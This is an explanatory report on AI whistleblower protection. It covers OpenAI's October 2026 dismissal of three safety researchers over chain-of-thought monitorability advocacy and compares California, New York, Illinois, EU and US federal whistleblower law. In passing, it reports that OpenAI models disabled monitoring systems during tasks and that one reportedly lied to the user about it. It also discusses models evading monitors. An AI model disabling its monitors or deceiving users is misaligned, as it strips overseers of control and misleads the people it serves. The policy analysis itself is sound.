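A leak may also be too incomplete for outsiders to check. Claims by insiders who are careful not to leak are hard to check for much the same reason. When the *Right to Warn* letter appeared in 2024, Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the signers called their company reckless but gave few details. The signers blamed their confidentiality agreements for the lack of detail.

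### When a safety concern is about a secret design

Some leaks, such as a report that executives ignored a warning, inform the public about a danger without helping competitors. Other leaks help only competitors. In October 2026 OpenAI said that an employee who had returned to Apple had sent more than 100 confidential files to personal accounts, including images of unreleased devices, engineering data and information about suppliers. Apple said its investigation had found no confidential OpenAI information, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it*. If OpenAI is right, the files would be valuable to Apple, but the public would learn nothing from them about the dangers of AI.

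Safety information can be a technical secret when the danger comes from a model's design. People or other AI systems can read a model's chain of thought for signs that it is doing something it shouldn't. The chain of thought therefore matters for monitorability, the degree to which people can follow what an AI system is doing by reading its written reasoning and actions. A developer could build a model that does more of its reasoning in internal calculations and writes less of it down. The model might be better at hard problems, but people could learn less from its chain of thought about how it reached an answer.

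On 1 September 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique of this kind. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* calls it "opaque recurrence". Recurrence generally means feeding the results of a model's internal calculations back into the model so it can do more work between written steps.

The public had good reason to care about this. OpenAI has since disclosed two cases in which its models disabled monitoring systems during a task, and in one, Astra reportedly lied to the user about it. But competitors could also learn from the article that the technique might be worth trying. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused" and worried about starting a race to build models that nobody can monitor. Outsiders could not tell which parts of the article he thought were wrong, because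 the design is secret.

A company can publish some safety information without giving away the design. For example, it could report how often monitors catch misbehaviour in each new model without explaining why the rate had fallen. Separating safety information from design details is harder when employees want several companies to agree not to use a design. The agreement would have to describe the design precisely enough to avoid loopholes, and that description might reveal the secret.

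### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, spent the summer of 2026 promoting an agreement of this kind. He and his colleague Tomek Korbak had led a 2025 paper, with co-authors from several frontier developers, which argued that companies should preserve their ability to read chains of thought. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid more opaque designs. Balesni posted a link to the proposal in an OpenAI Slack channel with two dozen members, including Pachocki.

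By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss the subject with Greenblatt, and that he then gave Greenblatt a version of the proposal without company secrets.

Korbak was also OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He argued internally that METR would not get enough access, while Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. METR hired Greenblatt to help analyse the logs, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was now both an approved investigator of the attack and an outside campaigner on model design, which may have made it harder to tell which conversations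 with him OpenAI had approved.

Within weeks of The Information's article, OpenAI began looking for its source. In late September its security team called in employees including Balesni, Korbak and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team. Security officers asked the three to unlock their personal phones and saw that some of them had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

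In its dispute with Apple, OpenAI complained that Apple had monitored the personal messages of Chang Liu, an OpenAI employee, without authorisation after he left Apple. OpenAI did ask the researchers before looking at their phones, but an employee whom the company can dismiss at will has little freedom to refuse.

On 1 October, about a week after the phone inspections, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. Korbak said a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

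A week later Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the groups that oversee safety at OpenAI. They denied being The Information's source and said the article had undermined their own work on limits across the industry. They urged OpenAI to preserve monitorability and to honour Altman's 12 September promise to give outside evaluators access like that of employees. They also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

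OpenAI replied on 9 October that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Two days earlier, a research leader had told staff in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

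On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Casar asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and requested answers by 13 November. No reply from OpenAI appears to be public, and the three do not appear to have sued.

The two sides' accounts differ on most of the important points:

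| | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | Repeated violations of clear information policies | A pretext for punishing safety advocacy and work with outsiders |
| Contact with outsiders | The misconduct went beyond work with an evaluator | Talking to METR was Korbak's job, and Balesni had permission to talk to Greenblatt |
| Signal | Not an approved channel, but not the only reason | Disappearing messages are a basic security practice |
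| Wang's access to an executive's email | The access itself was not a problem | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |

Neither side disputes the use of Signal, the disappearing messages or Wang's access to the email. Each side denies the other's main allegation.

OpenAI has not disclosed what the sensitive information was, who received it, which rule the researchers broke, or whether it found The Information's source. The researchers say they received no written reasons. Korbak says OpenAI told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, while Balesni says the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly accessing the executive's email. The three also mention a rumour about a shared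 board-level memo, but say OpenAI never raised it with them.

### Why outsiders cannot tell retaliation from enforcement

OpenAI may have enforced a rule that it would have enforced against anyone, or it may have wanted to get rid of three persistent critics and looked for a rule they had broken. It may also have made an honest mistake while searching for a leaker. Balesni has said that part of him wishes the cause were "just a badly executed investigation" combined with paranoia and lack of sleep.

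These explanations are hard to tell apart because the researchers' work could have led to their dismissal either way. People who argue for outside oversight and work closely with evaluators have more chances both to annoy executives and to give away a secret. The timing looks suspicious because OpenAI dismissed the researchers less than three weeks after Altman had promised outsiders more access. But anyone investigating a leak would have started with staff who talked to outsiders. The disappearing messages prove little, since they could as easily have cleared the researchers as incriminated them.

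OpenAI's silence about the details could also have more than one explanation. thezvi, who is sympathetic to the researchers, accepts that a company can have legal, ethical and practical reasons not to explain a dismissal in public. He also notes that OpenAI mentioned a further breach of trust in its reply but did not say whether it had told the three what the breach was. If OpenAI did withhold the details from them in private, a wish to protect them from public accusations would not explain it, but caution about a lawsuit might, because their lawyers could use a written explanation against the company.

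Several kinds of record would help to settle the question:

- The investigation report would show whether OpenAI had found a specific disclosure or only suspicious behaviour.
- The policies in force in August and September, and any permissions given to Korbak and Balesni, would show whether the two had reason to think their conversations were allowed.
- Executives' messages might show whether anyone had wanted to dismiss the three before the investigation began.
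- Wang's requests to the IT department would support or contradict her account of the email.
- Disciplinary records would show what happened to other staff who used Signal for work or mishandled similar information.

The disciplinary records may be the most useful. If they showed that OpenAI had tolerated the same conduct from employees who did not criticise it, even a real violation would look like a pretext for dismissal.

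A letter from Casar and his colleagues cannot force OpenAI to release these records, but a court could. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that it disregarded "red flags" and failed to keep its models secure. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general also accused OpenAI of having an internal culture that puts growth ahead of safety. The case could therefore expose internal safety warnings, but it is about security, so the state's lawyers may never ask for the dismissed researchers' files.

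### Earlier disputes at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its superalignment team, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In an interview summarised in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner said he had earlier written a memo warning that the company needed to protect its model weights and algorithms from Chinese espionage. He said he gave the memo to the board after a major security incident and then received an official warning for doing so. OpenAI has said his security concerns did not lead to his dismissal.

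OpenAI dismissed another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, at the same time, also over alleged leaking. Neither he nor the company seems to have published a detailed account, so his case provides little evidence about OpenAI's motives.

A dispute over publishing research led to Timnit Gebru's exit from Google in December 2020. Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, had written a paper with colleagues about the risks of large language models. Google asked her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. She set conditions for staying and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google did not meet them. Google replied that it was accepting her resignation immediately, but Gebru said it had fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of AI research at Google, said the paper ignored relevant research and her team had submitted it too late for proper review. Google also objected to an email in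 which she had criticised the company to colleagues.

Gebru, Aschenbrenner and the three researchers dismissed in 2026 had all raised concerns that were inconvenient for their employers. In each case, the company said the researcher had broken a rule or failed to follow a procedure. Aschenbrenner says he knew which document the company objected to, while the three researchers say they never learned what information they were accused of mishandling. Girish Sastry, a former OpenAI employee quoted by thezvi, thinks there have been too many such cases at OpenAI to be a coincidence.

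The known cases do not show how often AI companies retaliate. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Punishing everyone who publicly favoured a slower pace would have meant dismissing hundreds of people, but the company might still retaliate against the few who work with outside investigators. Dismissals also account for few of the safety researchers OpenAI has lost. Kokotajlo told Fortune that most of those who left in 2024 had given up.

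News coverage can suggest a pattern of retaliation where there is none, because a dismissed safety researcher attracts more attention than an engineer dismissed for copying hardware drawings. It can also hide a pattern, because some people leave quietly. To detect retaliation, an investigator would have to compare the dismissal rates of critics and other staff who had broken similar rules. At a hypothetical company, 20 critics and 80 other employees mishandle information, and a newspaper learns only that the company dismissed three of the critics. The newspaper cannot tell whether the company singled them out. If the company also dismissed 12 of the others, it treated both groups alike, dismissing 15 per cent of each. If it dismissed only one of the others, it probably singled out the critics.

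### How unclear rules discourage permitted conversations

A chilling effect occurs when fear of punishment makes people avoid speech that is allowed. Unclear rules can cause this, as can severe punishment. OpenAI has not identified the offence for which it dismissed Korbak, so his colleagues may suspect that it was a document, the use of Signal, the disappearing messages or too much contact with outsiders. Their safest response is to avoid all of these. If OpenAI had announced that it dismissed him for sending Greenblatt a particular design document, they would know not to send such documents and could go on discussing incidents with METR.

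The earlier rule for deciding whether to speak shows how much this uncertainty can matter. The employee in that example would lose $4 million if the company dismissed her, and she expected $200,000 of benefit from speaking and $50,000 of other costs. Suppose she wants to tell an evaluator about a fault, and a written policy clearly allows it. She might put the chance of dismissal at 1 per cent, which would make her expected cost $90,000. That is less than the expected benefit, so she would speak.

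Now suppose the policy is unclear, and she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it forbids the conversation. If it does, she expects a 50 per cent chance of dismissal. Her overall chance of dismissal rises to 10.8 per cent and her expected cost to $482,000, so she keeps quiet, and the company loses a conversation that its policy may have allowed.

Companies cannot write a rule for every situation in advance. The researchers themselves wrote that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was still developing its policies as it went on. A very precise rule may also help a determined leaker stay just within it. But employees would have less to fear if the company warned them over a first unclear case and dismissed them only for conduct it had already prohibited. OpenAI says its policies were already clear.

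### Signs of changed behaviour since October

There is very little independent evidence that staff have behaved differently since the dismissals. Korbak said in late October that unnamed former colleagues had told him they were afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. His account is secondhand, and he has an interest in the dispute. thezvi observed that current OpenAI employees had not publicly commented on the case. They may have been afraid, but they may also have known too little to judge it.

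Some people with inside knowledge were apparently still talking to reporters, since Axios published its report on unreleased models on 24 November. But the sources may have worked at Anthropic or spoken before the dismissals. Talking anonymously to reporters may also feel safer than working openly with an evaluator. If so, the dismissals could discourage authorised contact without stopping leaks.

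Contracts, as well as fear, are changing how staff deal with outside evaluators. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under Apollo's terms, an employee who is not on a pre-approved list can approach the assessors but must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story reposted by Head Topics. Such an employee could therefore complain to the assessors about her managers only with the company's knowledge.

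Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so in its report. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the work but thinks it falls well short of the access Altman promised. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can choose which staff the assessors speak to. OpenAI responded to such criticism by saying that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

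These terms partly provide the clear rules that the three researchers had asked for, but they also restrict the informal conversations that the three wanted to protect. If assessors hear fewer concerns from OpenAI's staff in 2027, the terms may be the reason, even if nobody is afraid to speak. Assessors could help to distinguish the effect of the terms from that of fear by recording how many pre-approved employees decline to speak, since the terms allow those employees to talk.

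## What whistleblower law protects

Whistleblower laws limit an employer's power to punish people who report wrongdoing. Most of them protect reports of illegal conduct, such as illegal waste dumping at a chemical plant, but many of the dangers that worry AI companies' staff involve no illegal conduct. For example, a researcher who thinks a planned model will be dangerously hard to monitor often can't name a rule that the company is breaking. The people who signed the *Right to Warn* letter in 2024 complained of this gap. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help the signers because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

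Legislators can close this gap by protecting reports of serious danger whether or not anyone has broken a law, or by making more of the dangerous conduct illegal, so that ordinary whistleblower law covers reports of it.

Whether a law protects an employee depends on whether it covers her, what she reports, whom she tells and how good her reasons are. An employee can be right about a danger and still be lawfully fired for telling the wrong person. If the law does protect her, the value of that protection depends on what she can win and whether her employer can make her sign it away.

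### California's two routes

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law on frontier AI in force since January 2026, uses both methods. Its special protection applies only to "covered employees", whom Paul Hastings' *California Enacts New AI Safety and Transparency Laws* defines as staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher would normally qualify, but an engineer who trains models might not, even if she noticed the danger first. No court appears to have decided who the definition covers.

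A covered employee can report that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk", even if they are legal. But the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident would have to contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. It would also have to involve one of three things:

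- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight;
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

A chatbot that worsened thousands of users' mental illnesses one at a time would not meet this definition. The attack on Hugging Face also fell far below the thresholds. But the law covers risks as well as harm, so if an employee had good evidence that OpenAI's agents might do something far worse, that concern could still be protected.

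California's law protects a covered employee who reports a problem to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct it. She is protected even if she is mistaken, as long as she had reasonable cause to believe what she reported. The list of recipients does not include evaluators, journalists or the state's Office of Emergency Services, although the same law requires that office to collect incident reports from companies and the public. An employee who reported a legal but dangerous plan to that office might therefore not be protected.

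Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use it. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the company must update the employee every month and give its officers and directors a summary every quarter. The company must also tell staff about their rights every year, which should help people who feel uncomfortable asking how to report a concern.

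An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and the company must pay her legal fees if she wins. A developer also can't make or enforce a contract that prevents a protected report.

SB 53 also protects staff by a second route, which may matter to more people. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and bars them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A large developer that breaks its published framework therefore now breaks California law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that any employee who reports such a breach is protected, not only safety staff. The protection comes from section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, an older and more general law. SB 53 leaves that law intact, in a clause reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*.

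The weakness of this route is that the company writes the framework. If a developer promises to test whether people can monitor each new model, its staff can report a skipped test, but they have very little to report if it promises only to "consider" monitoring. Stronger whistleblower protection could therefore tempt companies to make vaguer promises.

California's rules also apply only to people whose employment contracts fall under California law. A Google DeepMind researcher in London must rely on British law, which protects some reports of danger to a person's health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law.

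### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, appears to add no whistleblower protection. But since 2022 the state's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, has covered reports of lawbreaking and of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. It protects current and former employees and many independent contractors, and it doesn't require the danger to threaten a minimum number of deaths. An employee must try to tell her employer before going to a public body, except in emergencies and some other cases.

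In 2025, Illinois extended its Whistleblower Act to cover reports of substantial and specific dangers. Staff there can use that act regardless of what SB 315, the state's frontier AI law, adds to it. On paper, an ordinary engineer in New York or Illinois therefore has wider protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law than one in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

### The European Union

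The European Union's whistleblower directive of 2019 sets minimum rules that each member state writes into national law. From August 2026, the EU's AI Act applies those rules to reports of breaches of the Act.

The directive covers an unusually wide range of people, including former employees, job applicants, contractors, shareholders and colleagues who help someone report. They can report a breach that has happened or is very likely to happen. The conduct must still be illegal, but the AI Act expands what is illegal for AI developers. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", so a developer that ignores a serious danger may be breaking the law even if no rule mentions that danger.

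People can report within the company or go straight to an authority. In November 2025 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, opened an online tool for anonymous reports. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) call it the world's first whistleblowing channel specialised in AI in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Their co-author Karl Koch of AIWI advised the AI Office while it was developing the channel.

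European law differs most from American law in how it treats disclosures to the press. The directive can protect someone who goes public if she first reported to the authorities and they took no appropriate action within the time limit. It can also protect her if she reasonably believes that the danger to the public is imminent, or that the authorities would not deal with the problem or would expose her to retaliation.

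EU law protects a whistleblower if she has reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true. If her employer punishes her, it must prove that it did so for a reason other than her report. She can't waive these rights by contract, and she can break a non-disclosure agreement if she has reasonable grounds to think this is necessary to reveal a breach of the law. Each member state decides what compensation she can get.

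The directive's protection is much less clear for an employee in San Francisco. She can send a report to the AI Office about a model sold in Europe, but courts have not decided whether European law would protect her if her American employer then dismissed her.

### US securities rules

Rule 21F-17 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forbids impeding anyone from telling the SEC about a possible violation of securities law. Threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement can break the rule. The 2024 complaint about OpenAI's agreements concerned restrictions of this kind. Gitau and colleagues explain that the SEC does not have to show that an agreement silenced anyone, and that it has repeatedly used the rule against contract terms. The SEC can therefore act against a restrictive agreement before anyone has risked a report, whereas laws against retaliation help only after someone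 has spoken up.

But the rule covers only securities matters. A model's danger becomes a securities matter if, for example, the company misleads investors about it. An employee can't rely on the rule to discuss a risk that her company has described honestly to its shareholders.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gives staff of listed companies further protection when they report fraud against shareholders to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 brought its staff under this law. OpenAI remains unlisted, so a researcher there may have quite different rights from one at Anthropic, even if both believe that their companies have lied to investors about the same danger.

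In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the whistleblower protections in Sarbanes-Oxley also cover employees of a listed company's contractors. Courts have not decided whether an unpaid evaluator, such as METR in its work inside Anthropic, counts as a contractor under the law.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

No U.S. federal law specifically protects people who report AI dangers. The proposed *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792 in the Senate, H.R. 3460 in the House) would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of any employer, not only those at frontier developers.

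They could report an "AI violation", which the bill defines in two ways. The first is any violation of federal law related to AI or committed while developing, deploying or using it. The second is a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The second definition would let them report many dangers even where no law had been broken.

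Staff could also report an "AI security vulnerability", meaning a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about Chinese espionage would probably have qualified, but sharing a document with outside researchers, as he also did, would not have been protected, because they were not permitted recipients.

The permitted recipients of a report are regulators, law enforcement agencies, the attorney general, members and committees of Congress, supervisors, and others working for the employer who can investigate or stop the misconduct. The person reporting needs only a reasonable belief in what they report. An employer could not dismiss, demote, threaten, blacklist or harass someone for such a report, or discriminate against them after they left. The protection for former staff could matter when a company decides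 which of them may sell their shares.

Under the bill, an employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. The procedure is borrowed from a law that protects aviation whistleblowers. The employee would have to show that her report contributed to the punishment. The company could then defend itself by proving, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, and she had not caused the delay in bad faith, she could take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury.

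An employee could miss the deadline for the first complaint, because the aviation law allows only 90 days and the bill sets no other deadline for that step. For the later court case, the bill bars claims brought more than six years after the retaliation or more than three years after the employee learned the relevant facts. Gitau and colleagues take this to mean whichever date is later, but the bill does not say so. Their reading would explain why the bill also has a ten-year limit, which would otherwise have no effect.

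An employee who won her case would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force her into private arbitration first.

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with members of both parties in May 2025. The Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions rather than to the one Grassley chairs. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to the labour committee's chairman in support.

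In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), and appears not to have progressed since. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses of the next Congress and seem eager to investigate technology companies. That may help the bill, which already has Democratic sponsors, but the incoming leaders have many other AI proposals to consider.

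### What AIWI wants to change

AIWI supports the bill, but in July 2026 it published a long list of proposed amendments with the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, a think tank. The most important amendment concerns the words "failure to appropriately respond". Federal employees are already protected when they report a substantial and specific danger, and they do not have to show that anyone responded badly to it. Under the bill, an AI company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response, such as a meeting or a new working group. The wording also creates a problem for the first person to raise an alarm, because it is hard to say that anyone has failed to respond before her manager has had a chance to.

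Removing the phrase would not protect every worried employee, because the danger would still have to be specific. Courts applying the same words to federal employees have considered how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. A researcher who thinks that AI in general has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone would probably not meet that standard. She would have a better case if she had found that a particular model evades its monitors.

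Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to protect outside evaluators. METR's staff are employees of METR, so the bill would protect them from retaliation by METR but not by the developer they examine. The proposed amendment would cover anyone whom a developer gives access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. Narrow definitions have excluded whistleblowers before. The Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 Sarbanes-Oxley complaints, many because the complainant worked for a subsidiary instead of the listed company. Congress later changed the law. But evaluators probably fear most that the developer will withdraw their access, and a right to sue for lost wages would not help with that. This may be why the amendment would cover organisations as well as people.

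The bill does not say whether double back pay includes equity. Courts have sometimes treated stock options as recoverable, but Gitau and colleagues call the law unsettled and cite a recent decision that options are not "wages". The employee in the earlier example would lose $300,000 in pay and $3.7 million in unvested equity. If a court doubled only her pay, she would receive $600,000, or 15 per cent of her $4 million loss. Even with a certain win, she would speak only if she thought the chance of retaliation was below about 4.4 per cent, compared with 3.75 per cent without the law. If the court doubled the equity as well, she would receive $8 million and would have no financial reason to keep quiet. Getting her job back could also restore the shares, but only if the company let them continue to vest.

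AIWI's proposals on visas and contracts address pressures that employees face before any lawsuit. If an employer withdrew an employee's visa sponsorship because she made a protected report, she could get permission to stay and work for up to two years, renewable while her complaint was pending. A ban modelled on the SEC's rule would stop companies from using agreements that discourage protected reports. The existing clause against waivers helps less, because an employee who believes her contract forbids her to speak may never learn that a court would not enforce that restriction.

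Another amendment would make courts presume retaliation if an employer acted against an employee within 90 days of a report, unless the employer could prove otherwise. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, an allegation she denies. The presumption would have required OpenAI to prove its account, but it would not have decided who was right. It would also help an employee who filed a report because she expected to be dismissed for poor work.

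The remaining amendments would cover violations of state AI laws and protect people who refuse illegal orders. They would also add fines of up to 1 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue, and prison terms for managers who retaliate. AIWI also proposes protecting disclosure to the public in some circumstances, much as the EU does. AIWI campaigns for whistleblowers, so it pays more attention to gaps in their protection than to the costs for employers.

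### A researcher with four people to tell

A hypothetical case shows how these laws work. A safety researcher in San Francisco works for a large frontier developer that is not publicly traded. The company plans a model that will write down less of its reasoning. In tests of a prototype, monitors catch half of its misbehaviour, compared with 90 per cent for the current model. She thinks the plan is dangerous but knows of no law against it, and she considers telling her manager, a regulator, an outside evaluator or a reporter.

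The table assumes that she needs the law's protection because the company has not authorised the conversation.

| Law | Manager | Regulator | Outside evaluator | Reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's protection for reports of danger | Yes, if the danger meets the "catastrophic" test | Yes, on the same test, for the attorney general or a federal authority | No | No |
| California's general law | Only for a breach of law | Only for a breach of law | No | No |
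| EU directive, if it applies to her | For a breach of the AI Act | For a breach of the AI Act | Only if she meets the conditions for going public | Only if she meets the conditions for going public |
| US securities rules | Little or none | The SEC, about securities violations | No | No |
| Federal bill, if it passes | Probably, but "failure to respond" is a difficulty | Probably, and Congress too | No | No |

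An employee who warns about a new AI model first has to describe a catastrophe it could cause. If she tells her manager only that the model will be harder to supervise, the company could argue that she has reported the loss of a safeguard and not a specific danger. She would be better protected if she explained how the unmonitored model might carry out a cyberattack that kills more than 50 people, and why her tests make that a real possibility. Courts have not decided how direct the connection between the lost safeguard and the catastrophe must be.

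The company's published framework may help her. If the company promised in it not to use a model internally until monitors catch a certain share of misbehaviour, using the new model could break SB 53. Any colleague could then report the breach under the general law. But if she reports while the model is still only planned, the company could argue that it has not yet broken its promise.

The attorney general can enforce SB 53, but if she reports a dangerous plan that breaks no rule, his office may have nothing to enforce. The law would then reduce her risk of retaliation, but it wouldn't improve her chance of making a difference, which also matters under the earlier rule for deciding whether to speak.

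An employee can safely talk to an evaluator only if the company permits it. None of the American laws in the table would protect her if she gave the evaluator her test results on her own initiative, even though the evaluator would probably understand them better than most regulators would. A company and its staff can also disagree badly about what it has permitted, as OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 shows.

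A researcher in the United States who takes a warning about her AI company to a reporter has almost no legal protection. The company could dismiss her and sue her for revealing trade secrets, even if her warning was accurate. A European colleague might have some protection, but only if she could point to a breach of the AI Act and met one of the legal conditions for going public.

The researcher would have much stronger legal protection than when she first warned about the design, but only after the model had deceived the company and the company had failed to report it. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* counts it as a critical safety incident when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer must report such an incident to the state within 15 days. If it did not,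 any employee could report the failure as a breach of law.

### The case against wider protection

Employers fear that wider protection would encourage false or careless reports. The laws in the table require reasonable grounds, or at least good faith, so an employee who invents a danger gets no protection. Companies would still have to investigate honest mistakes, but that burden is small compared with the benefit if some reports reveal serious faults. The objection is stronger against AIWI's proposal to protect public disclosure of imminent dangers. Some AI researchers sincerely believe that a catastrophe could come within a few years, and once they had made the information public, a court would have to decide which of their fears were reasonable.

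Companies also have good reason to worry that whistleblowers will reveal their secrets. SB 53 limits this risk by specifying who can receive protected reports and by exempting covered employees' reports from the state's public records law. The federal bill is looser because it would let an employee tell any member of Congress and does not require the member's office to keep the information confidential. A 2016 federal law already protects people from trade secret claims when they confidentially tell a government official or a lawyer about a suspected violation of law. Like most whistleblower laws, it does not clearly cover secrets that reveal a danger but no violation of law.

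The cost of compliance is a weak objection to SB 53, since only developers with more than $500 million in revenue must run the anonymous channel. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that several business groups opposed an earlier version of SB 53 and Anthropic supported it, but their positions concerned the whole bill, not just its whistleblower rules. The cost of compliance is a stronger objection to the federal bill, which would apply to OpenAI and also to a small hospital that uses AI. The hospital might have to defend itself in court, though it would not have to set up a reporting system.

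### Whether federal law could replace state protection

Technology companies often object to rules that differ from state to state. Congress can override state laws (pre-emption), but the President can't do so alone. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes an executive order in which President Trump told federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and consider withholding money from states that have them. Governors of both parties objected. The order puts pressure on states, but SB 53 remains in force unless a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it.

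The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would set federal safety rules for the largest models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the office of one of the package's authors said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". It is unclear whether that includes California's protection for covered employees. The three states' general whistleblower laws seem less likely to be affected because they are not specifically about AI.

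Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the draft federal bill Anthropic circulated in autumn 2026 would also replace state rules on public risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, and would require developers to maintain whistleblower protections. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* notes that Anthropic had said in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law".

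Thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes critics who doubted that the draft was strong enough to justify the exchange. One said it would replace almost all of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft lets states keep addressing whistleblower laws and that any ambiguity in its wording favours the states. His statement appears in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

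If Cimino is right, the draft would leave California's whistleblower rules in place but could still reduce what they protect. An engineer outside the safety team is now protected when she reports that her company has broken its published framework, because SB 53 makes the breach illegal. If a federal law replaced that duty with an equally strong one, she would still be protected when reporting a breach, because California's general whistleblower law also covers federal violations. If the federal duty were weaker, some conduct that she can now safely report would become legal, and she would lose her protection for reporting it.

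## Reporting channels, rewards, legal help and staff organisation

Whistleblower law mostly helps an employee after her company has punished her. Before that, she needs someone to report to, a reason to think reporting will do some good, and advice on how to do it safely.

### How an internal report should travel

In a hypothetical case, an engineer discovers that her manager left out failed runs when sending safety test results to the executives who approve releases. She wants to report this inside the company.

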